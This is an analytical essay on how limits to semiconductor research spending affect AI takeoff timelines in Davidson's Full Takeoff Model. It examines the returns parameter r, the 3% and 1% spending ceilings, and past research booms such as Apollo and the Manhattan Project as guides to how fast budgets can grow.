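# Limits on spending on AI hardware research, and what they do to takeoff timelines

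## How research spending on chips enters a takeoff forecast

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that could do a modest share of human mental work to AI that could do all of it. Forecasters try to estimate how long it will last, since a short takeoff would leave governments, companies and safety researchers little time to react. AI systems have become more capable as developers trained them with more computation, so many forecasters start by estimating how fast the supply of computation can grow. Some of that growth comes from buying more chips and some from better chips, which depend on research spending. These forecasters therefore also need to estimate how large the research budget can become, and how soon.

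The main example is the Full Takeoff Model, a computer simulation described in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) and coded by the research organisation Epoch AI. Davidson defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ending when it could readily automate 100% of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks.

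The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson concedes in the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. His best guess is that training AGI takes about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training AI at the 20% mark, though he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. Takeoff lasts roughly as long as developers need to achieve that increase, and the median across many simulation runs with different inputs is about three years.

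### Three factors that multiply

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. For the largest training run at any moment, it breaks down as follows:

effective compute = dollars spent on computation × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, so FLOP per dollar measures how much computation a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark. The chip does about 10^15 operations a second and cost around $40,000, so it provides roughly 10^18 operations per dollar if it runs continuously for a year. Software efficiency rises when a new algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations.

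Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. (These are continuous rates, so 17% means multiplying by e to the power 0.17 each year, an increase of 18.5%.) Suppose dollars spent grow at 22%, FLOP per dollar at 25% and software efficiency at 31%. These rates are close to Davidson's figures for the period when developers can no longer claim a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. Effective compute then grows at 78% a year and rises tenfold about every three years. Chip improvement accounts for about a third of this growth.

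Hardware research raises only the middle factor, FLOP per dollar, while building factories and buying more chips raises the number of dollars spent. To separate the two, Davidson makes the simplifying assumption that all improvement in FLOP per dollar comes from research and all growth in global spending goes to buying more chips. This leaves out the possibility that buyers bid up the price of chips during a boom. *GATE* also makes explicit that a better algorithm raises the output of every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips bought later.

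Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, on which Davidson built, extrapolated FLOP per dollar directly, assuming it would double every 2.5 years until it neared a maximum. The report did not model research spending, so a limit on that spending could not change its forecast.

### From research money to better chips

Davidson replaced the extrapolated line with a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in the economics of innovation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. "Endogenous" means that progress comes from research inside the model instead of arriving by itself. The "semi" is there because progress continues at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. The core of it fits in one line:

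growth rate of FLOP per dollar = r × growth rate of cumulative research input

Cumulative research input is all research spending to date, adjusted for inflation. The parameter r is the number of times FLOP per dollar doubles when cumulative input doubles once. Davidson's central value of r for chips is 5.2.

The Full Takeoff Model puts the semiconductor industry's research budget at $80 billion a year in 2022. If that budget had grown at 5% a year for a very long time, past spending would add up to twenty times the current budget, or $1.6 trillion, and would also be growing at 5%. With r at 5.2, FLOP per dollar would grow at 26% a year and double in a little under three years. Each doubling requires cumulative spending to rise by about 14%, so the first would cost about $230 billion and the next about $260 billion.

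Economists describe this rising price by saying that ideas get harder to find. Each doubling costs more than the one before it, by a factor of 2 to the power 1/r, so chip research gets harder over time even with an r of 5.2. That value is easy to misread as a sign that research gets easier, because a small percentage increase in input yields a large percentage increase in output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also reports that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has historically required an ever-increasing quantity of research.

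Some versions of the model split r into two parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the usual definition, r = λ/β, where β expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, and λ expresses how much additional progress comes from doing more research in the same year. If research teams duplicate one another's work, λ is below one and doubling a year's budget yields less than double the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows by integration that past spending matters because the level of technology, raised to the power β, grows with the sum of all research so far, net of duplication.

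### Where the value of r comes from

Davidson's estimate uses research spending on semiconductors as its input, taken from data that Nicholas Bloom and co-authors compiled for their paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). Davidson extended their dollar series past 2015 at the recent rate of growth and corrected it for inflation. For output, he read FLOP per dollar in 1970, 2008 and 2018 off a chart in the Bio Anchors report, and added a separate series from Epoch AI on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. He then divided one growth rate by the other.

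| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |
| All chips, 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| All chips, 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| All chips, 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |

Davidson chose the GPU figure as his median for the present. The other estimates show the spread, but their periods overlap, so the four are far from independent. The method also credits semiconductor research with all of the improvement, including any that came from larger production runs or from advances in neighbouring fields such as materials science. Davidson notes that one could count all research on computing and electronics, perhaps $400 billion a year, or only the few billion dollars that went into designing AI chips. The wider the category, the less room the budget has to grow before it reaches a limit. In the simulation,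 r also shrinks towards zero as chips approach physical limits, so 5.2 is a starting value.

Later work has mostly reused this estimate without improving it. *GATE* adopts 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, but multiplies the exponent on spending by 0.35 because additional dollars partly raise the pay of scarce researchers. The resulting parameters, 0.14 and 0.0769, imply that a sustained doubling of research spending yields only about 1.8 doublings of FLOP per dollar in the long run. This large cut is questionable because Davidson measured research input in dollars, so his 5.2 already reflects any effect that past spending lost to higher pay. The cut makes sense only if future spending will buy less research per dollar than past spending did, which could well be true in a sudden boom but is much less likely with gradual growth.

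More recent evidence on the output side comes from Epoch AI, which calculated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and found growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November 2026, still lists that figure. As a continuous rate it is about 40%, compared with 28% in Davidson's GPU series. Davidson had instead expected progress to slow further during the 2020s until investors took more interest, because the growth of cumulative research input was drifting down from 5% towards 4%.

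The new figure, however, covers a short period in which growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI also weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and counts peak operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, which Davidson's sources did not do. It has no figure for research spending to compare with the result. With r at 5.2, growth of 40% would require cumulative research input to grow at 7.7%. The true r was higher if input grew more slowly than that, and lower if it grew faster. The measurement therefore supports starting a forecast from a faster pace of chip improvement, but it leaves r about as uncertain as before.

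### A yearly budget and a cumulative total

Davidson expects spending on AI to grow much faster once investors and governments see what AI could be worth, a point he calls the "wake-up". In the simulation, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, well before the 20% at which takeoff begins. From then on, the budget for hardware research grows 17% a year instead of 4% or 5%.

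Higher research spending improves chips only after a delay, because FLOP per dollar depends on cumulative spending and one year's budget is a small part of that total. In the example above, if the budget doubles overnight from $80 billion to $160 billion, the total is only about 5% higher after one year than it would have been, and 39% higher after ten years at twice the old level. The initial delay is longer if spending starts to grow faster without a jump in its level. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, after spending growth switches from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative input takes about eight years to pass 10%. Davidson warns that if the switch coincides with the start of takeoff, more than a decade will pass before FLOP per dollar improves at its new pace.

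The table shows the factor by which FLOP per dollar has risen on each of these paths, calculated with the formula. The calculation starts from the same $80 billion budget and $1.6 trillion total, holds r at 5.2 and leaves out duplication.

| Years after the change | Budget keeps growing at 5% | Growth switches to 17% | Budget doubles at once, then grows at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
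| 3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 13 | 79 | 76 |

Over three years, the median length of takeoff in the simulation, switching to 17% growth makes chips only about 16% better per dollar than they would otherwise have been. A single doubling of the budget makes them almost twice as good over the same period, because r magnifies even a modest rise in the cumulative total. The faster growth rate takes about ten years to catch up. The time between the wake-up and takeoff therefore matters a good deal, because the cumulative total starts to grow faster during those years.

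This arithmetic uses three separate assumptions that discussions of research spending often conflate: how fast the budget grows, whether it can jump, and where it stops. The Full Takeoff Model includes the faster growth but not the jump. Davidson worries that this makes the model too cautious, and thinks spending could plausibly more than double in one quick step after the wake-up. He is also unsure that the field could use so much money productively. The last column of the table is calculated as if twice the money bought twice the research, but with *GATE*'s multiplier of 0.35, a doubled budget would buy only about 27% more research labour.

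The stopping point, or ceiling, is the highest level of hardware research spending that a model allows. Davidson sets it at 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion a year. This ceiling doesn't affect the table, because ten years of growth at 17% bring an $80 billion budget to only around $440 billion. A ceiling affects a forecast only if it binds, meaning that spending reaches it before the forecast event. A lower ceiling could bind within those ten years, and so could a higher one if the budget jumped or grew much faster than 17%.

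## Davidson's ceiling of 3% of world output

Davidson derived the 3% ceiling from a guess about how much the world might eventually spend on chips. He calls the calculation "one anchor" and gives it a single paragraph of his full report. It has four steps:

1. The semiconductor industry earned about $550 billion a year and spent about $70 billion on research, which Davidson gives as a ratio of six.
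2. Chip revenue grows towards $30 trillion a year as AI takes over work that people do now.
3. At the same ratio, research spending grows towards $5 trillion a year.
4. The whole world spent only about $2 trillion a year on research in every field, so Davidson halves the result to $2.5 trillion, or about 3% of world output.

A budget of $2.5 trillion is about 35 times the $70 billion Davidson starts from. He estimates that this leaves room for about 20 years of growth at 17% a year.

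### Errors in the arithmetic

The first step contains a slip, because 550 divided by 70 is 7.9, not six. Davidson's figures put the chip industry's research-to-revenue ratio (yearly research spending divided by yearly sales) at about 13%, while his "six" would require 17%. With the correct ratio, $30 trillion of chip revenue implies $3.8 trillion of research instead of $5 trillion. Halving that gives $1.9 trillion, or 2.2% of world output. The simulation itself starts from a research budget of $80 billion, which would lower the 7.9 to 6.9 and raise the implied research to $4.4 trillion, still less than $5 trillion.

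The figure for world output is also inconsistent. Thirty trillion dollars is 30% of $100 trillion, but $2.5 trillion is 3% of $85 trillion. This matters less than the slip in the ratio, since either figure is a fair rounding for the early 2020s.

Davidson's halving in the last step is a judgement, and his reason for it doesn't support the number he chose. If the size of the world's research effort limits how much chip research can absorb, the ceiling should be a fraction of the $2 trillion now spent on all research. His ceiling of $2.5 trillion is 25% more than that total. It could be defended if total research would grow a great deal during an AI boom, but then the current total is a weak reason for the halving.

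### Two limits on chip spending

The $30 trillion matters more than any of this, because Davidson's report gives two incompatible figures for it. In the passage on chip spending, he says the model caps world spending on computation at 10% of output, about $10 trillion a year. In the next sentence he asks "Why 30%?" and then explains the 10%. A later footnote and the derivation of the research ceiling both use 30%. The most likely explanation is that Davidson lowered the limit from 30% to 10% while revising and missed the places that depended on it.

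The reasoning behind the limit is the same for both numbers. About 60% of world output goes to wages. If AI comes to play the role that human brains play now, the world might pay a comparable share to rent the chips that AI runs on. Davidson cuts the 60%, partly because running AI involves other costs and partly because he thinks AI labour may earn less than human labour does, for instance if physical inputs become the bottleneck and thinking becomes cheap. This argument gives no reason to choose 10% over 30%, and the choice changes the research ceiling by a factor of three.

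| Yearly chip spending | Revenue per dollar of research | Implied research | Share of $85 trillion | Share after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 6 (Davidson's figure) | $5.0 trillion | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| $30 trillion | 7.9 (corrected) | $3.8 trillion | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| $10 trillion | 6 (Davidson's figure) | $1.7 trillion | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| $10 trillion | 7.9 (corrected) | $1.3 trillion | 1.5% | 0.7% |

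With the lower limit and the correct ratio, chip research comes to $1.3 trillion, or 1.5% of world output. That is still about two thirds of what the world now spends on all research, but because it is less than the total, Davidson's reason for halving no longer applies.

Even $1.3 trillion probably overstates what the ratio implies. The 10% is what people pay to rent chips, and that rent also covers electricity, buildings, financing and the owner's profit. Chip makers would receive only part of it, but the 13% ratio applies to their sales. If they received half, the implied research spending would also fall by half. This is a better reason for halving than the one Davidson gives.

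Davidson's research ceiling is also based on the chip revenue of a world that spends 10% of its output on computation, but he mentions that his simulation typically reaches AGI before spending gets that high. A ceiling for the years before AGI would have to be based on the lower chip revenue of those years.

### The ceiling in the released model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), the summary that Open Philanthropy published in June 2023, gives a lower ceiling. It states in a footnote that the Full Takeoff Model caps total hardware research spending at 1% of world output, a third of the ceiling in the full report. That is about $850 billion a year if world output is $85 trillion.

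The footnote doesn't explain the difference, but the table suggests a reason. Davidson's own steps, including the ratio of six and the halving, give 1.0% if chip spending stops at 10% of output. The cost of the largest training run differs by the same factor. In the full report, it could eventually reach 3% of world output, because the run would use a tenth of the world's chips and chips would take 30% of output. In the summary, that cost levels off at about 1%. Both differences are consistent with a single revision in which Davidson lowered the limit on chip spending from 30% to 10% of output and updated the summary but only parts of the full report.

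Anyone who wants to reproduce the forecast should therefore start from 1% and treat 3% as the value from a draft. They should also check the inputs of any particular run, because users can change them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that visitors to the public website can enter their own parameters in a "playground". The code, published as Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, reads its inputs from a spreadsheet that users can copy and edit. Published results also differ. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of the simulation, reports a median date of 2045 for AGI and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while the summary gives 2043 and about three years. These differences are small, and nothing shows that the ceiling caused them.

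Both ceilings are shares of output, so they rise as the economy grows. Davidson's estimate that spending could grow for 20 years before reaching the ceiling treats the ceiling as fixed at $2.5 trillion. In the simulation, world output grows at about 3% a year before counting AI's effects, so a budget growing at 17% a year gains on the ceiling at only 14% a year. A budget starting at $80 billion would take about 25 years to reach 3% of output and about 17 years to reach 1%. The ceilings rise faster once AI speeds up economic growth.

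### What counts as hardware research

These waiting times also depend on which research is counted in the starting budget. Davidson counts all semiconductor research, at $70 billion or $80 billion a year. A narrower count would include only AI chip design. Nvidia, which had about 80% of the market for AI processors, spent about $4 billion on research in 2021, though some of that went to other products. The widest count he considers is all research on computing and electronics, which is about a fifth of world research spending, or $400 billion.

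The next table shows how much each budget could grow before reaching either ceiling, and how long that would take at 17% growth a year, with world output fixed at $85 trillion.

| What counts | Starting budget | Growth to $2.5 trillion (3%) | Growth to $850 billion (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | $4 billion | 625-fold, 38 years | 210-fold, 32 years |
| All semiconductors | $80 billion | 31-fold, 20 years | 11-fold, 14 years |
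| Computing and electronics | $400 billion | 6-fold, 11 years | 2-fold, 4 years |

Under the widest definition of hardware research, the budget can only double before it reaches the 1% ceiling. Under the narrowest, spending at this pace would not reach either ceiling in any plausible forecast. The room for growth therefore depends as much on the definition as on the ceiling.

However, changing the starting budget also requires re-estimating the returns parameter r, because Davidson's estimate of r comes from the same spending data. Nvidia's research budget grew at about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, while the FLOP per dollar of GPUs grew at about 28%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of roughly 2, compared with 5.2 for semiconductor research as a whole. The narrow budget can double many more times before reaching the ceiling, but each doubling yields much less progress.

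The ratio of research to revenue changes as well. Davidson put the AI chip market at about $20 billion, so $4 billion of research would be a fifth of sales. At that ratio, $10 trillion of chip spending implies $2 trillion of research, not $1.3 trillion. Nvidia can devote so much of its revenue to research partly because TSMC manufactures its chips. TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print the chips' circuits, both do research that improves Nvidia's products but isn't in Nvidia's budget.

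Davidson thinks the right category depends on the time horizon. Over a few years, engineers can make a lot of progress by tailoring existing manufacturing technology to AI, and spending on AI chip design is the best guide to that. Over several decades, further progress would require new kinds of computing, which draw on electronics and materials science in general. He concludes that his middle category may make the model underestimate progress in the short run and overestimate it in the long run. The short run is more relevant to a takeoff of about three years, though the research that prepares for takeoff starts earlier.

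### Whether research keeps pace with chip sales

It is somewhat plausible to forecast research spending as a constant share of revenue. Chip companies fund research largely from sales, and a bigger market makes any given improvement worth more. Past growth is also roughly consistent with a constant share, since semiconductor revenue grew about 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 and real research spending grew about 4% a year from 2000 to 2020.

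The rule has less support when sales grow quickly. According to figures Davidson collected, TSMC's revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021, while its research spending grew only 4% or 5% a year. At those rates, the ratio of research spending to revenue halves in a little over seven years. One reason is that a chip design is a fixed cost, which the company pays once whether it sells a million copies or ten million. Nvidia's sales also grew much faster than its research budget in the boom that began in 2022.

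Davidson's growth rates don't keep the ratio of research to chip spending constant either. He assumes that after the wake-up, global spending on chips grows at 22% a year and research at 17%. Starting from $550 billion and $70 billion, chip spending would reach $10 trillion after about 13 years. Research would then be about $660 billion, or 7% of chip spending, down from 13% at the start. If chip spending reached $30 trillion five years later, the ratio would fall to 5%. Davidson therefore sets his ceiling by assuming that research keeps up with chip spending, although his growth rates imply that it falls behind.

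The strongest argument for a higher ratio concerns the payoff to research. Davidson points out that a developer about to spend $1 trillion on computation for one training run could afford to spend $500 billion on research that doubled FLOP per dollar, since the same run would then cost half as much. His model prices the first such doubling at only about $230 billion. More generally, the model implies a simple formula for what one more dollar of research saves chip buyers each year:

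yearly saving per research dollar = r × yearly chip spending ÷ cumulative research input

With r at 5.2, chip spending of $550 billion a year and cumulative research of $1.6 trillion, each additional research dollar saves about $1.80 a year. If research spending grows at 17% a year until it reaches $2.5 trillion a year, cumulative research will be about $16 trillion. If the world then spends $10 trillion a year on chips, each additional research dollar will save about $3.30 a year. On these numbers, low returns would be a strange reason to stop increasing research spending at 3% of world output.

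The calculation depends heavily on r, which the simulation lowers as chips approach physical limits. If r stayed at 5.2 until spending reached that budget, FLOP per dollar would have risen about 150,000-fold, so a lower value is much more likely by then. With an r of 1, the saving drops to about 60 cents a year, which is still a high return for an investment that yields savings for several years.

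Despite returns this high, the industry spends only 13% of its revenue on research today, partly because the savings go mostly to the people who buy chips. A chip company invests only as long as it can recover the cost through its own prices and sales, and rivals can also learn from its work. If the largest buyers or a government paid for research directly, they would have reason to spend well above the historical ratio. The ratio is therefore a fair guide to what chip companies will spend on their own, but not an upper limit on what the world could spend if it made this research a priority.

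### Scarce specialists and competing uses

A shortage of suitable people is a more convincing reason for spending to stop growing. At today's average cost per researcher, $2.5 trillion would pay for a quarter more people than the world's research workforce across all fields. Davidson thinks enough skilled people work in finance, physics and materials science for the field to double every three or four years. That is plausible for the first doubling or two, but getting from $80 billion to $2.5 trillion takes five, and each requires recruiting as many people as the field already employs.

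Spending could keep rising after the supply of good recruits ran out, through higher salaries or the hiring of less able people. A world that reached the ceiling by spending 3% of its output on chip research might therefore get far less than 3% of output's worth of research at today's quality. Davidson writes that he is forecasting research inputs adjusted for quality. The forecast depends on this adjusted amount because r relates research input to improvements in chips, and higher salaries alone add no research input.

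A share of world output is an awkward way to express this limit, because the ceiling rises automatically with the economy and the number of people who can design a chip or develop a manufacturing process does not. In a boom, the ceiling on research spending would rise just when specialists were hardest to find. A limit on the number of researchers would describe the constraint better, at least until AI systems could do much of the work. Davidson's 17% covers only human labour and ordinary equipment, not the value of AI used in research.

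A share of output is better suited to the other constraint, that people want the same resources for other uses. Three percent for research would come on top of the 10% or 30% for chips, so in the extreme case a third of world output would go to computation, leaving households and governments with less of everything else. Economic growth from AI would soften this. Davidson thinks AI could add $10 trillion a year at the start of takeoff. A research budget of $2.5 trillion would take a quarter of that, and a budget of $850 billion less than a tenth. Competing uses therefore seem to be a weak constraint on research once AI adds that much, and a stronger one beforehand, when investors would be paying for a benefit they had not yet seen.

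### Comparison with national research budgets

What countries spend on research of all kinds gives some idea of how much a society will tolerate. Davidson cites $2 trillion for the whole world, which is about 2.4% of world output of $85 trillion. Israel and South Korea spend the highest shares of any country, roughly 6% and 5% of their output, while the United States spends about 3.5%.

If chip research rose to the 3% ceiling and all other research continued at its present level, the world would spend about 5.2% of its output on research, slightly more than South Korea does. Under the 1% ceiling, it would spend about 3.3%, a little less than the United States does. Some countries already spend this much, but Israel and South Korea are small, rich economies that sell the results of their research to the rest of the world. The world as a whole has no outside customers, and it includes many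 poor countries that have few researchers and more urgent uses for the money.

The concentration of research in one industry would be much more unusual than the total spending. Semiconductor research accounts for about 4% of the world's research spending today. It would account for about 31% at the 1% ceiling and 57% at the 3% ceiling, even if every other field kept its current funding. Reaching 1% would already require an extraordinary shift of talent into chips, though a world convinced of AI's value might manage it over 15 years or so. Reaching 3% would mean building a second research system larger than the existing one, and Davidson's derivation, once corrected, gives no reason to expect that before AGI.

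## Past research booms as a guide to how fast budgets can grow

A ceiling matters only if spending gets near it, which depends on how fast the budget grows. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a best guess that real spending on hardware research grows 17% a year after the wake-up. Growth below 8% would surprise him, because research fields often grow that fast without a boom. Growth above 35% would also surprise him, because the semiconductor field would have to double every two years, and he thinks even American space research grew no faster than that from a small base.

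Davidson collects growth rates from past cases, calls them only weakly relevant, and picks 17% by judgement.

| Research spending | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| US defence | 1950–62 | 15% |
| US civilian (federal) | 1950–66 | 17% |
| US space | 1954–66 | 36% |
| All US federal research | 1937–53 | 11% |
| Semiconductors | since about 1970 | 10%, slowing to 4% |
| Other research fields | various | 2–10% |
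| ASML | 2016–21 | 17% |
| Nvidia | 2016–21 | 19% |
| TSMC | recent years | 4–5% |

The number of papers about covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, which also made him more confident that scientists can and will change fields, though he doubts that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the existing experts. This is weak evidence about chips, because a biologist could write about covid with skills and equipment already at hand, while a physicist who moves into chip manufacturing has to learn processes that a few companies keep secret.

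Davidson describes his central estimate as a doubling every 3.5 years, which requires growth of 20% rather than 17%. At 17%, a budget takes 4.1 years to double. He also says his estimate is a little above the trends he lists. That fits 20% better, since 17% only equals the figures for civilian research and ASML. Over ten years, the budget would grow 7.2-fold at 20% and 5.5-fold at 17%.

### Checking the American figures

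Official budget data roughly confirm the three main American rates. The next table takes its defence and civilian research figures from the inflation-adjusted series in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables*. Its space figures are NASA's spending in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The last column continues each series to 1970.

| Research spending | Davidson's rate | Budget data, same years | Budget data, same start to 1970 |
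|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, 1950–62 | 15% | 16% | 9% |
| Civilian, 1950–66 | 17% | 19% | 14% |
| Space, 1954–66 | 36% | 37% | 25% |

Davidson's periods end at or near the peak of each boom, so his rates describe how fast a budget can grow during a boom. In his forecast, spending that grows 17% a year takes about 20 years to reach his higher ceiling, but none of the three budgets grew for that long. Defence research spending levelled off after 1962, and civilian research spending was 23% lower in 1970 than in 1966.

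Two of the three precedents also overlap, because NASA's research counts as civilian research. By 1966 it made up two thirds of the civilian total. Without NASA, civilian research grew 12% or 13% a year from 1950 to 1966, so much of the 17% growth rate comes from the space race, which Davidson lists separately.

The space figure is an average of two very different periods. Until 1958, the money went to NASA's predecessor, a small aeronautics agency whose budget rose slowly. From 1958 to 1966, NASA's research spending grew at 52% a year after inflation. This undermines one of Davidson's two reasons for doubting growth above 35%, since an American research programme exceeded that rate for eight years. But NASA's spending started at around $350 million in 2000 prices, so his other reason, that a large field is hard to double in two years, still stands.

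The defence figure is the least reliable. In the 2007 budget's data, defence research spending more than doubles in 1959. The Aerospace Industries Association's *National Technology Support 1971* (1971) reprints an older series from the federal budgets of the early 1970s, which also includes spending on research facilities. In that series, the Defense Department's spending rises by only 14% in 1959. The older figures are much higher than the 2007 figures for the years before 1959 and almost the same afterwards. Officials probably changed what they counted as research, which would make much of the apparent boom in 1959 an accounting change.

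The Defense Department's research commitments, which the Aerospace Industries Association lists separately from spending, grew 18% a year after inflation from 1950 to 1962. However, they almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1953, during the Korean War, and then grew only 9% a year. They rose by about half in 1959, so some of that year's increase was probably real. Part of the wartime rise may also be an accounting change, because the budget data show research spending rising by only about 80% over the same three years. The sources agree more closely on civilian research. Commitments in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant* grew about 25% a year from 1955 to 1966, compared with 26% for spending in the budget data.

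If defence research did jump and then grow moderately, it is a precedent for the one-time jump that Davidson left out of his model. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a clearer case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, officials first expected it to cost $148 million over three years, but it cost $2.2 billion over five. By 1944, congressional leaders were approving the money without knowing what it was for. A government that feels threatened can evidently raise a research budget much faster than 17% a year, at least from a low level.

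### The share of output that past booms reached

Davidson uses these booms only to estimate a growth rate, but they also show what share of its output a country has been willing to spend on research. The table lists the highest share each boom reached and the dollar value of the same share of world output, taking world output as $85 trillion.

| Spending | Peak share of US output | When | Same share of world output |
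|---|---|---|---|
| Energy research after the oil crises | 0.1% | 1980 | $85 billion |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 1946 | $340 billion |
| Apollo programme | 0.4% | 1966 | $340 billion |
| Civilian federal research | 1.0% | 1965–67 | $850 billion |
| All federal research | 2.2% | 1964 | $1.9 trillion |
| All US research, public and private | about 3% | mid-1960s | $2.6 trillion |

The first three rows come from the Congressional Research Service, the next two from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables*, and the last from the Aerospace Industries Association.

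The 1% ceiling in the released model is two and a half times the share of output that the United States spent on Apollo or the Manhattan Project at their peaks. The 3% ceiling is about the highest share that American government and business together have spent on research in all fields. Both ceilings are shares of world output, so the whole world would have to spend at these rates to reach them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so an American chip programme on Apollo's scale would cost about 0.1% of world output. That would roughly double the $80 billion that the semiconductor industry already spends on research.

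These comparisons also overstate the precedent for the ceilings, because much of the money in the large programmes went to building things. The Manhattan Project paid for uranium and plutonium plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Of Apollo's $19.4 billion, $6.4 billion went to Saturn V rockets and $5.9 billion to the spacecraft. The closest equivalent is a chip factory, which doesn't count as hardware research. Both programmes therefore spent less than 0.4% of output on research in the strict sense.

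None of the peaks lasted long. Federal research spending stayed at or above 2% of output from 1964 to 1967, and had fallen to 1.2% by 1974. NASA's research spending was within 15% of its peak for only three years, and by 1970 it had fallen by about 40% after inflation. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked in its final year. Energy research spending grew about 28% a year from 1973 to 1979 (calculated from U.S. Government Printing Office data), then fell by more than half by 1987.

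These shares do not establish the most a country could afford. The Manhattan Project and Apollo shrank because they had achieved their goals, so they never tested whether the economy could support more. The government was also the only customer for both. Chip research pays for itself through sales, so it could keep growing as long as better chips earn more than they cost to develop. Energy research was more like chip research, since private firms were meant to use the results, and its funding fell when cheaper oil made those results less valuable. A fall in the expected profits from AI could also reduce funding for chip research, even if the technology continued to improve.

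### Whether more money buys more research

Davidson's 17% growth rate is for spending, and part of that growth could go into higher pay instead of more researchers. Among his precedents, only the 2–10% for other research fields adjusts for pay. It comes from Bloom and co-authors, who divided spending by the salary of a highly skilled worker, so a general rise in such salaries doesn't count as growth. Davidson thinks the figures would be only slightly higher in ordinary inflation-adjusted dollars.

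The effect on pay could be larger in a boom. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data to show that higher government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, above all for specialists close to defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

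If those estimates assume that every extra dollar buys extra research, doubling the budget would buy 67% to 77% more research, not 100%. Budget growth of 17% would then buy research growth of about 12% to 14%. The loss is much larger in *GATE*, where doubling the budget buys only 27% more research labour. Davidson's r already reflects past pay rises, so only the extra pay inflation that comes from growing faster than before should count against the 17%.

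There is some reason to expect such additional inflation. Postrel reports in *rerouting the pork barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the pay rises that defence specialists got. If engineers had moved easily between specialities, the pay gap should have attracted enough of them to close it. Davidson's forecast relies on this kind of movement, from finance, physics and materials science into chips. Higher wages also raise costs for employers outside the boom. Goolsbee argues that government funding crowds out private research in this way, and a boom in AI chip design could similarly make it more expensive to develop manufacturing equipment or memory chips, which AI systems also need.

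The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, is a more recent case of fast growth from a large base. According to the U.S. Government Printing Office, its research spending rose from $11.9 billion in 1998 to an estimated $25.2 billion in 2004. After inflation, spending grew by 89% in total, or about 11% a year, which is well below 17% even though the increase had strong political support. These figures measure growth in spending, not in the amount of research, because they don't separate money for additional scientists from money for higher salaries or more expensive equipment.

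### Training and duplicated work

Researchers' pay rises less if enough new people enter the field, but training them takes years. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body that wanted more federal research money, reported that the number of graduates in natural science and engineering rose significantly from 1955 to 1960, as research funding grew, and stopped rising after 1965. It also warned about the long delay between starting training and starting a career. Students who choose a subject during a boom can finish after it has ended, and that risk may discourage them from entering chip research unless they expect demand to last. Governments could also pay for training directly. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) considers this as an alternative to funding more research.

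As a rough calculation, suppose that pay per researcher stays constant and that careers last 40 years, so 2.5% of researchers leave each year. A field growing at 5% a year has to recruit about 8% of its workforce annually, and a field growing at 17% has to recruit about 21%. After four years of 17% growth, about half of the field's researchers would have less than four years' experience in it. Experienced researchers would spend much of their time training them, which would lower output just when spending is rising fastest.

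Duplicated work also makes research booms more expensive. The Manhattan Project developed uranium and plutonium as bomb fuels at the same time because its managers weren't sure which they could produce. Working on both saved time but cost more than trying one first. A boom in chip research would probably involve a lot of duplication too, with rival companies funding similar designs and each pursuing several at once.

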